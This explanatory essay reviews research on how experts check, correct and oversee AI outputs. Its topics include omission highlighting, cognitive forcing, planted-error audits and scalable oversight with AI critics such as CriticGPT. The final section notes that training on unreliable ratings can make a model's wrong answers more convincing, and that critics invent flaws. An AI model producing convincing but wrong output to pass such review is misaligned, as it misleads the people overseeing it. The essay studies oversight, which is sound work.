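Xu and colleagues found large gains in accuracy and speed from rearranging documents, not from adding links. Their 18 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, checked summaries of collections of 60 news articles. They used three displays, all with the same claims, labels and highlighted evidence. The first listed the articles. The second placed the most relevant articles nearest the summary and arranged them vertically in the order of its sentences. The third grouped articles on similar subjects and placed the summary's sentences among them.

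Participants answered ten questions with each display. They scored 6.33 with the list and 8.61 with either of the other layouts. They were fastest with the layout that followed the summary, averaging 8.24 minutes compared with 12.25 for the list. They also found that layout less mentally demanding.

If all ten questions carried equal weight, more than half of the improvement in score came from two of them, which asked what topics the articles covered and how many articles discussed a given topic. These two questions are much easier to answer by looking at groups on a map than by going through a list of 60 articles.

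The layouts made little difference on the three questions about whether the sources supported the summary. Participants were somewhat better at identifying a contradicted claim when the display grouped similar articles, but this result was weak, and they were no better at identifying unsupported claims. The interface also already labelled claims as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, so the answers provide little evidence about whether people would notice a wrong label. A doctor would have to notice one if the software wrongly marked Mr Ellis's bleeding history as supported.

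The three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 NASA researchers | 18 people from a university mailing list | Eight people |
| Task | Edit a draft about unfamiliar papers | Answer ten set questions about a summary | Assess answers about four documents |
| What varied | Claim links or simpler links | Layout of the documents | Minimal passages, search results or neither |
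| Main outcomes | Trust and amount of editing | Correct answers and time | Rated usefulness |

When a question has a fixed answer, people know what to look for in the display and when to stop. An editor has to decide which statements to doubt, how far to check them and how to rewrite them. Better displays may therefore help people find information without making them edit more. Irons and colleagues similarly found that retrieved paragraphs made non-experts faster but no more accurate.

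Only Lin and colleagues included a condition without links or passages, and they didn't report accuracy. So none of the three studies can show that claim-level links help people catch more errors than they would without links.

### What the output leaves out

The letter about Mr Ellis leaves out the kidney test he needs in a week. A doctor could follow every link from the letter to the record, confirm or correct every statement, and still miss the omission, because the letter has no statement about the test to link from.

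To find omissions, software has to start from the source, identify what is important and look for it in the output. PaperTrail's red cards did this for claims relevant to the user's question. Xu and colleagues' map can reveal larger gaps. In one example, every sentence of a summary lay near the business articles, and none lay near a group of 26 articles on dark matter and high-speed aircraft engines. The map would help an editor notice a missing subject, but it probably wouldn't reveal a smaller omission, such as a blood test missing from a summary written for a doctor.

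*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed method for medical summaries. A language model scores how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it. The interface highlights source sentences that seem to be important and missing from the summary. The researchers used example documents to set the highlighting thresholds so that, on average, the interface would miss no more than 15% of the true omissions.

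Such a low miss rate can require a lot of reading. The system highlighted 29% of the source sentences for recorded consultations. For two collections of longer hospital records, it highlighted 62% and 66%, so a doctor saves little time by reading only the highlights.

Three clinicians from the research team tested an earlier version in 75 reviews of medical summaries. About half of the reviews included highlights. The clinicians marked missing content and edited the summaries. The interface also flagged summary statements that the source might not support.

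| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| True omissions that clinicians marked themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| True omissions that either the clinician or the software marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes omissions that the software highlighted but the clinician did not mark. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. Only about 18% of the highlighted sentences were true omissions, though the clinicians' own marks were no more precise. Another language model judged which omissions were true, and doctors don't fully agree with it or with one another about what a summary should include.

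The edited summaries provide little evidence of a benefit. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without highlights, according to an automated check. Clinicians corrected or removed 56% of unsupported sentences with the system and 47% without it, but they were no more likely to change the ones it had flagged than the ones it had missed. As with PaperTrail, the extra information did not clearly change what people did to the text. The study included only three clinicians, who were testing their own team's system, so it can't settle the question, but it comes closer than the others to measuring what a hospital would need to know.

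The highlights didn't save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 AI-drafted reports as roughly equal in quality to their own, but did not report significant time savings. The researchers attribute this to physicians' responsibility for the report, which requires them to check all of it even when the draft is accurate. Links could make each check shorter, but a doctor who is also looking for omissions still has to read much of the record.

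Some facts missing from the letter are also missing from the record. If Mr Ellis takes ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, his risk of bleeding on apixaban is higher, but no entry mentions the ibuprofen. Software can't find this by checking the letter against the record or the record against the letter, so someone has to ask him.

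## Does making experts think first keep them checking?

An expert may never open the links to evidence on her screen, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't open any. **Cognitive forcing** is an interface step that makes a person think or decide before accepting an AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which such steps improved clinicians' diagnoses more than teaching them about bias in advance did.

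With AI, the step usually takes one of these forms:

- The expert records her own answer, then sees the AI's and may change hers.
- The system holds back its answer for a set time, in the hope that she will form a view while she waits.
- The system shows its answer only if she asks for it. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, and someone who has asked may read the answer more carefully.
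- Before she can accept the output, she has to give a reason for it or name something that could be wrong with it.

Requiring an expert to record an answer forces her to at least choose one, whereas she can spend a 30-second delay reading her email.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms with 199 American crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

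Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. In the forcing versions, participants saw the same suggestion and explanation after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. Each person used two of the displays.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
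|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

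Forcing barely changed accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. On those figures, forcing produces more right answers only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. That threshold is imprecise, but Chen and colleagues' tutors showed the same pattern, with greater scepticism leading them to miss some right answers as well as avoid some wrong ones.

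The forcing versions hurt user ratings less than the paper's summary suggests. On five-point scales, participants found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but those two differences could be due to chance. The evidence for the trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues describe is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with displays they liked and trusted more.

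People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most. The researchers split participants at the median score. When the AI was wrong, 2% of high scorers got both the ingredient and its best replacement right without forcing, and 11% did with it. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 percentage points). The high scorers were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing versions less.

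Buçinca and colleagues expect similar results among experts, because experts also use mental shortcuts. That is reasonable, but their study can't confirm it because the participants were crowd workers paid $2.50 to swap ingredients. A doctor also has more to lose from delays. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 drafts would take her 50 minutes. The researchers suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which requires a system that can identify those cases. Xu and colleagues' model could not have done so, because its confidence was similarly high for right and wrong answers.

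### Questioning the AI's plan

Professionals often have to check a long draft rather than a single choice. Some AI tools first show a plan of the steps they will take, so the user can notice a misunderstanding early. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reported an experiment on such plans with 214 people from various occupations in Britain and the United States.

Participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced in advance for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the plan carried over into the draft.

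After a first look at the plan, 60 participants just clicked "Proceed". Another 45 chose a step and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. Another 50 picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and 59 did both tasks. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

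The group that identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that answered the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective step. It did rank first, but their main comparison doesn't establish that it was better than no forcing.

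An appendix to the paper reverses the order of the groups in the main text. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group without forcing. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were hard and shows open-minded thinkers as less accurate, so it most likely counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. If so, the assumptions question raised accuracy from 48% to 67%. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion.

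The what-if question performed poorly even though it clearly made people think. Participants in separate interviews described it as deep but demanding, and one found it "more mental work than I expected". But imagining how a plan might fail doesn't necessarily lead people to the step that is already wrong. The assumptions question may have worked better because it was more specific. One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, and the question led them to notice that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have.

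GPT-4o also wrote the assumptions that participants could choose from. This made the question quick to answer, but a model that misunderstands a task may leave its own misunderstanding off the list.

Participants' ratings again did not match the measured effect. They found the two questions together most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce acceptance of flawed work.

### Asking for evidence before a verdict

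At the Duolingo English Test, an online exam used in university admissions, trained proctors review recordings for signs of cheating. One AI signal flags typing patterns that suggest a candidate is copying text instead of composing it. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that the test's researchers published in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. The researchers added fake alerts to past sessions in which no one had cheated, then gave those sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors routinely scored above 90% on accuracy checks but upheld half of the fake alerts.

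The researchers then told proctors to treat each alert as preliminary and to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Proctors rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%, but they also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%, so some of the gain came from greater scepticism towards all alerts. On these figures, the new rule increases the number of correct decisions as long as more than 16% of alerts are false. If a false accusation does more harm than a missed case of cheating, the rule is worthwhile even when a smaller share of alerts is false.

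The researchers used the two sets of instructions one after the other and did not assign proctors to them at random, so something else may have changed in between. But unlike in the other two experiments, the participants were professionals doing their normal job. The rule also required more than reflection, because proctors had to watch the video to cite a moment in it, whereas they could answer a what-if question without reconsidering their first impression.

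### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Experts decide first when, for example, a radiologist records her reading or a doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Because the AI can't have influenced that judgment, agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the answer is right than agreement from someone who has already seen the AI's answer. Disagreements show which cases need another look. The record also lets a hospital count how often its experts abandon right answers after seeing the AI's output, as researchers do in experiments.

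Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw a recommendation only after deciding for themselves. In their own experiment, deciding first worked no better than waiting for the recommendation or clicking a button to see it. The case for having experts decide first therefore depends partly on the value of having a record of their initial judgment.

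If the AI output is a drafted note, forming a complete answer first means writing the note, which can make the process slower than working without AI. At the median speeds in Song and colleagues' study, writing a discharge note by hand and then editing a draft would take about 100 seconds per patient, compared with about 70 for just writing the note.

A doctor could instead record just the points that matter most. Before opening the letter about Mr Ellis, the invented patient on apixaban, she might read his record and write "bleeding history, kidney test in a week". She could then check the letter against her list and notice that it got the first point wrong and left out the second. Reading the record still takes time, and only a trial would show whether a short list catches enough errors to justify that time.

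The other risk is that she clings to what she wrote. In the earlier example, the expert is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 90, and the AI is right in 18 of their 26 disagreements. Even if she keeps her own answer in all eight disagreements where she is right, she has to switch to the AI's answer in more than 10 of the other 18 to beat the AI alone. Professionals may find this difficult, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study already gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and committing to an answer in writing could make them more reluctant to change it.

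When the expert and the AI disagree, a hospital could send both answers to a colleague without saying which came from the AI, so that the expert doesn't have to judge her own answer. In this example, the colleague would review about a quarter of the cases. That could be reasonable for mammograms but is probably too expensive for routine letters.

### Planted errors

Steps that force experts to think can become routine. A doctor who has to give a reason for accepting every AI draft may soon type "agrees with record" without looking at the record. A hospital can test whether she is still checking by planting known errors among her drafts and counting how many she catches.

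Airports have long tested screeners with planted threats. Screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun, and the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers when cancers were rare. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message that they missed it.

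Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that threat image projection makes threats more frequent and gives screeners feedback that real bags rarely provide. It also produces a score for each screener. Screeners typically catch between 80% and 90% of the projected threats, and at many airports in the European Union, those who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

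The same method would suit the checking of AI outputs, but the software would have to hold each altered draft until it had restored the correct text. Unlike a projected gun, which disappears when the screener moves on, a planted dose error stays in the letter unless someone removes it.

The share of planted errors that an expert catches is her catch rate. If she catches 80 of 100, it is 80%, but luck affects which errors she happened to meet and notice. The usual 95% margin is

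margin = 1.96 × √(catch rate × miss rate / number planted)

which gives 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points. Her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 72% to 88%. A colleague who catches 88 of 100 isn't clearly better, because the margin on the difference between them is about 10 points.

A narrower margin of error requires many more planted errors. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical expert who checks 40 drafts a day, one in 50 of which contains a planted error, and who catches 80% of the planted errors.

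| Errors planted | Margin in points | Drafts checked | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 | 1,250 | 31 |
| 100 | ±8 | 5,000 | 125 |
| 400 | ±4 | 20,000 | 500 |

A hospital could therefore measure one doctor's catch rate only about twice a year, and would struggle to spot a gradual decline. It could measure a department of 20 doctors much faster by pooling their results. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommend combining enough data before judging an individual screener. Planting errors more often would make measurement faster, but would take more of the doctor's time and make her work less like ordinary checking.

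The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors the expert misses. Suppose she finds 40 real errors in those 5,000 drafts. If she catches 80% of real errors too, there were about 50, so she missed about 10 and the AI's error rate is about 1%. Without planted errors, she would know only that she had found 40, and a less careful colleague who found 20 might conclude that the AI made half as many errors.

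The hospital has to count how often the doctor spoils correct drafts as well as how often the doctor catches errors. A catch rate alone isn't enough, because an airport screener who stops every bag will catch every projected image of a gun.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The estimate of 10 missed errors holds only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the expert catches half of the real errors, the 40 she found were out of 80, and she missed 40.

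Even airports have trouble making planted threats realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked. Of these images, 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. In 26%, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a bag or suitcase.

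Screeners may learn to look for flaws in the planted images instead of for weapons. If 34 of 100 planted threats have visible flaws and a screener catches all 34 and 80 overall, she caught 46 of the 66 realistic ones, or 70%. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose because about two thirds of the images look realistic.

In covert tests, people carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint on instruction. Across 1,184 such tests of 474 screeners, scores on projected images predicted who would find the real items. So imperfect planted errors can still help to identify weaker checkers, even if the catch rate they give is too high.

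When an error is planted in text, the surrounding text can reveal it. If one line of a letter is changed from "10 mg" to "100 mg", for example, the rest may still imply the lower dose. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by generating each draft from a plan that already contained the error. A hospital also has to plant the kinds of error its system makes, including omissions and plausible misreadings of the record. Hofer and Schwaninger similarly recommend that airports use a large collection of threats that represents what screeners have to find.

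A hospital could measure how often doctors catch errors by planting the AI's past mistakes in their work, but it knows only about the mistakes that someone caught. Too many of those will be easy to spot, so the measured catch rate will be too high. To find harder ones, the hospital could have several experts thoroughly check a random sample of drafts that a doctor has already approved, and plant the errors they find in later work. It would have to repeat this whenever the AI changes, since a new model may make different mistakes.

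## How can experts correct an output and add what it lacks?

How many outputs a correction affects depends on where the expert makes it. A doctor who deletes a wrong sentence from a discharge letter corrects only that letter. If she changes the instructions the system follows for every letter, she may prevent the mistake in thousands of them, or introduce a new mistake into all of them. Some systems also let experts edit the features a model has identified in a case, or the reasoning it has written, before it gives a final answer.

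| Where the expert intervenes | What she sees | What her correction changes | How her effort grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | The draft, or a query and its result | That output | With the number of outputs |
| Intermediate concepts | The features the model has identified, such as scaly skin | The model's answer for that case | With the number of cases and of features in each |
| Written reasoning | The model's argument and conclusion | The rest of the argument and the conclusion for that case | With the number of cases and the length of each argument |
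| Instructions | A small sample of cases | All later outputs | With the number of new kinds of error, plus checks of a sample |

### Editing a finished query

Analysts query databases in a language called SQL, which language models can now write for them. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand. The other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o turned a question into a query, which they could edit, regenerate or revise through chat. All 20 participants answered the same 12 questions, with hints that named the relevant columns.

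People with the tool took 31% less time per question than those who wrote queries by hand, but they answered 46% correctly, compared with 64%. This 18-point gap could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 39 points worse to 2 points better with the tool). It narrows to 14 points when one user, whose tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, is excluded. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

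More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted authors called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. A user could have noticed the error by reading the query, but not from the result. In recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud, satisfied remarks did not reliably indicate a right answer in either group, and one participant who declared a query correct then decided to "just verify it quickly."

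Ipeirotis and Zheng did not record the queries that GPT-4o first produced, so the study can't show how many errors people repaired or introduced. A successful repair fixes only one query, and unless someone saves the lesson, the next person who asks about Adam may get the same mistake.

### Adjusting the features behind a diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether certain features are present in an image and then bases its answer on those estimates. If it wrongly detects a feature, an expert can lower the estimate with a slider, and the model recalculates its answer. In earlier automated tests, accuracy rose when software replaced wrong estimates with the true values.

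*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would get the same benefit. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images that showed either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 features, such as plaque and scale, and was right on seven of the ten images.

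Seven participants made 93 adjustments, and the other five made none. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 78.6% and 78.0%. The study had no readings without AI, so it doesn't show whether the model helped either group.

The adjustments generally made the list of features more accurate or left its accuracy unchanged, but only 14 of the 93 changed the model's diagnosis. Participants adjusted features in 32 image readings. The model's diagnosis matched the participant's in 21 of these before the adjustments and in 21 after, so the corrections did not, on balance, bring the model closer to the experts. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights features differently from a dermatologist. If so, correcting the features isn't enough, because the expert may still disagree with the diagnosis the model derives from them.

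Sliders also limit what an expert can add. If a patient says that a mole has doubled in size in a month, a dermatologist will take that seriously but can't enter it in a list of visual features.

### Correcting the reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an expert objects to a step in a chat, the faulty step stays in the text from which the model continues. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tests editing the reasoning itself. A fact-checker comments on the reasoning in ordinary language, and a second, smaller model turns each comment into an edit that deletes a step, rewrites it or adds guidance. The main model then continues from the edited text and reaches a new verdict.

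In one example, a model treated an unreliable source as evidence and confused a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns. A fact-checker could tell the system to discard the source and distinguish the two bans. Her corrections don't depend on a fixed list of features, so she can add context that the system's designers did not foresee.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers in automated fact-checking tried the system and an ordinary chat on claims from a pool of 14, giving three rounds of feedback each time. They generally preferred the edited reasoning and found it less effort to work with. They rated such collaboration 3.3 out of 5 for how useful it would be in speeding up professional fact-checking. One participant reported that the system had misunderstood a comment and made wrong edits that were hard to recover from. The system also made basic mistakes that participants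 had to correct, such as confusing a person's own words with a journalist's paraphrase. These are five people's impressions and don't show whether their final verdicts were more accurate.

Sahnan and colleagues measured accuracy by replacing the fact-checker with another language model that could see the published fact-check. On 987 claims, the score for choosing the right label rose from 0.17 without feedback to 0.24 with feedback in a chat and 0.28 with edited reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference between chat and edited reasoning could be due to chance. Because the model replacing the fact-checker had the answer, the test measures how well the system uses good feedback, not how often a person would provide it.

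The paper also proves mathematically that editing can beat a chat, but the proof assumes that a faulty step always does some harm while it remains in the text. The experiments suggest that this harm was modest, because the system still scored 0.26 when it could add guidance but not delete or rewrite anything. Editing's advantage over a chat also shrank with some larger models, so it may be smaller still with the strongest current ones.

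### Refining the instructions

Correcting thousands of outputs one at a time takes experts a long time. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, asked experts to improve the AI's instructions instead. A Q-matrix is a table that links each test question to the knowledge or misconceptions it reveals. Experts usually build these tables by hand, and they often disagree.

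The study used a 26-question physics test on heat and temperature. Five physics education researchers, all with doctorates, annotated the same five questions and explained their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues turned the results into worked examples, added them to the instructions and had language models produce the whole table. They then measured how well each table helped predict the answers of about 614 students. On their main measure, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

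| Source of the table | Score |
|---|---|
| Published table made by experts | 0.717 |
| GPT-5 with rules but no expert examples | 0.727 |
| GPT-5 with rules and expert examples | 0.780 |

This is a good result for five annotated questions, but it is also the best among many combinations of models and settings. On a second measure, the size of the prediction errors, the examples helped three of the six models and made almost no difference to the other three. The five questions also appear to come from the same test the researchers used to judge the tables, so the score may overstate how well the examples would work on new questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a table that predicts students' answers better doesn't necessarily describe their misconceptions better.

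Experts who refine instructions save time by leaving most outputs unchecked. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 letters, 5% of which contain an error. A doctor who spends two minutes checking each letter would take about 33 hours and catch 80% of the errors, leaving 10 letters with an error. If she instead spent ten hours refining the instructions and reduced the error rate to 2%, 20 letters would contain an error.

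| Approach | Doctor's hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Check every letter | 33 | 10 |
| Improve the instructions, then check 100 letters | 13 | About 18 |
| Improve the instructions, then check every letter | 43 | 4 |

With 10,000 letters, improving the instructions and checking 100 letters would still take 13 hours, but it would leave about 200 errors. That many errors may be acceptable when tagging test questions but not when prescribing drugs. A mistaken instruction also affects every letter, so someone has to test each change on cases other than the ones that prompted it.

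### Right on the record, wrong for the patient

Contextualisation often begins with an output that contains no mistake. Suppose the letter about Mr Ellis, the invented patient on apixaban, says "He takes no other medicines that increase the risk of bleeding." The drug chart supports this. The doctor asks him anyway, and he says he buys ibuprofen at a supermarket for his knee. She advises him to stop taking it and rewrites the sentence.

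If the software saves only the old and new sentences, a developer who uses the correction later could wrongly conclude that the model misread the drug chart. To make the correction reusable, the interface also has to record why the doctor made it and where it applies.

| What to record | Entry for Mr Ellis |
|---|---|
| Original statement | He takes no other medicines that increase the risk of bleeding |
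| Corrected statement | He has been taking ibuprofen and has agreed to stop |
| Reason for the change | New fact; the draft matched the record |
| Source | Mr Ellis, in conversation with the doctor on 6 March |
| Where it applies | This patient only |
| When to check again | At his next medicines review |
| What else it affects | His medicines list and the advice on bleeding |

The doctor has also discovered that a letter shouldn't rule out other medicines until someone has asked about those bought without a prescription. That rule is useful for other patients, so it belongs in the system's instructions, while the ibuprofen belongs in Mr Ellis's record. Some facts apply beyond one patient but not everywhere. The Indian surgeon's knowledge that rural patients swim in borewells, for instance, is useful throughout his hospital but would be irrelevant in most cities.

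Filling in a form with seven fields would take longer than making most edits. The software could fill in the two statements, the author and the date, and ask the doctor for a reason only when she changes a fact. Doctors might still choose whichever reason is quickest to select, so a hospital would have to check the entries before relying on them.

Adding a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, either. Participants in Sahnan and colleagues' study complained that the model treated the evidence it had retrieved as sufficient even when it wasn't, and then speculated about missing details. They also said it responded poorly to their guidance, whether they gave it in the chat or by editing its reasoning.

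### Choosing among drafts

Instead of repairing one draft, an expert can select the best of several. This form of curation is useful when a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. If each draft has probability *p* of being right and the drafts fail independently, then

chance that at least one of *n* drafts is right = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four drafts are each right half the time and their errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one is right. But drafts from the same model often share mistakes. If all four rely on a drug chart that omits the patient's ibuprofen, none will mention it, and the doctor can't add it just by choosing a draft.

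In one version of Sahnan and colleagues' automated test, the stand-in expert only picked one of several solutions. The score on the 987 claims rose from 0.17 to 0.20, far less than with edited reasoning. The stand-in could see the published verdict, so a likely explanation is that the right label was often missing from the options.

Experts also need a standard for choosing among outputs. Zhang and colleagues compared candidate tables by how well they predicted students' answers, which is at least evidence from outside the model. An expert who picks the draft that reads best expresses only a preference. An interface should therefore let her reject every option and record whether she checked her choice or just preferred it.

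### Provisional and certified outputs

An output is provisional until someone has checked it. It is certified when a named person has checked it against stated evidence and takes responsibility for it. Afroogh and colleagues propose certifying AI systems through expert panels, standard tests for each field and audit trails. Certifying a system shows how it usually performs but doesn't establish that a particular output is right.

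They also argue that an output verified by experts is as reliable as a recommendation made by people alone. That is too generous, because the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed many errors. A note such as "Dr Shah checked the doses against the drug chart" is more informative than "verified", because readers can also see what she may not have checked.

The commentary *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) considers what happens when researchers build on provisional outputs. Verification debt is the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea creates debt only when researchers stop treating it as a suggestion and use it to design an experiment or support another claim, because an error can then spread.

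Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a map of each research project that links its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. For each item, the map records whether a person or an AI proposed it, and whether and when anyone checked it. Work stops at "decision gates" until someone has checked the claims on which the next step depends, or an accountable person has explicitly accepted that some remain unchecked. If an assumption later fails, everything that depends on it goes back for review.

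In Mr Ellis's case, signing the letter would be a decision gate. The statement about his other medicines rests on the assumption that the drug chart is complete. When he mentions the ibuprofen, that assumption proves false, and the map would show the doctor that she also has to revise the advice on bleeding.

Such records are more attractive when the volume of output is large. Celik and Al-Hashimi point to OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. The manuscripts had reached different stages of verification, and some later needed revision or withdrawal. A mathematician who builds on one needs to know its current status and which other results depend on it.

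The authors have not tested their proposed framework. They suggest measuring whether the map helps people find errors and trace corrections, and how much time it takes to maintain. They also warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look stronger and that a recorded check may have been superficial. AI agents could do much of the record-keeping, but they might leave out an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

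### Does the exchange teach both expert and model?

Afroogh and colleagues describe such interaction as two-way learning, in which experts become familiar with how the AI processes information and the AI becomes more attuned to how experts reason. They argue for this claim but do not test it.

There is some evidence that models can adapt to experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, expert examples improved GPT-5's table, at least as judged by students' answers. But the examples were only in GPT-5's instructions, so the model itself did not change, and the benefit would disappear without them. The skin model and the fact-checking system used corrections only for the case at hand. A system becomes more attuned to experts in general only if someone adds their corrections to its instructions or training data.

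The evidence that experts learn is weaker. Furby and colleagues found that dermatology experts made fewer adjustments as they worked through the ten images, which may mean that they had learned how the model responds or that they had lost interest. In one of the two groups, the adjustments increased again later. Ipeirotis and Zheng saw no clear increase in speed over the 12 questions, but everyone answered them in the same order, so harder later questions could have hidden an improvement. None of these studies tested whether experts became better at their own work without the AI.

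Training on edited drafts can also teach a model its own mistakes, like the "one week" that a surgeon left in his answer, because experts anchored on a draft are likely to leave too many of its mistakes in place. Suppose a model writes 1,000 letters and 100 contain an error. If doctors fix a third of these errors and a developer trains the next model on the letters they approve, about 67 letters with errors remain in the training data. The new model may then make fewer of the mistakes that doctors notice but just as many of the ones they miss. Doctors would edit less, and the hospital could mistake this for a large improvement in accuracy.

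This is an inference from how training works, and the size of the effect is unknown. A hospital could reduce the risk by asking doctors to write some letters before they see a draft and using those letters to test the model. The software could also record which sentences a doctor checked, so that developers don't treat every unedited sentence as approved.

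## How can experts check work beyond their own ability?

The surgeons who edited GPT-4o's drafts could spot a wrong fasting time because they already knew the right one. A mathematician reading an AI's proof of an open problem has no known answer to compare it with and may need months to follow the argument. **Scalable oversight** means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge alone.

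An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right has to go by how it looks. Jain and colleagues warn about such unreliable ratings, and training on them can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

Evaluators already miss errors in ordinary chatbot answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied answers in OpenAI's training data that a paid reviewer had rated flawless. A second reviewer working alone rated 6% of these answers much lower. Among answers that an AI critic had flagged, the figure was 24% when the second reviewer could read the critic's comments. The comparison exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers and its comments may have swayed some reviewers. But both figures show that some "flawless" answers had serious faults.

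### Critics that point out flaws

AI critics are useful because confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, read a question and an answer, usually computer code, and commented on passages it quoted. In one example, a function had to refuse any file outside the folder "/safedir", but the code only checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass this check. A programmer who had missed the flaw could confirm it in a minute by trying "/safedir2".

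To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and described each one as though they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The contractors knew where each bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that would rank highly.

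CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They believe some programmers could beat CriticGPT.

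The critic also invented flaws. Critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug, but also to include false or trivial complaints. The researchers could control the length of critiques by generating 28 candidates and changing how much they favoured length when selecting among them, but they did not establish which setting was best.

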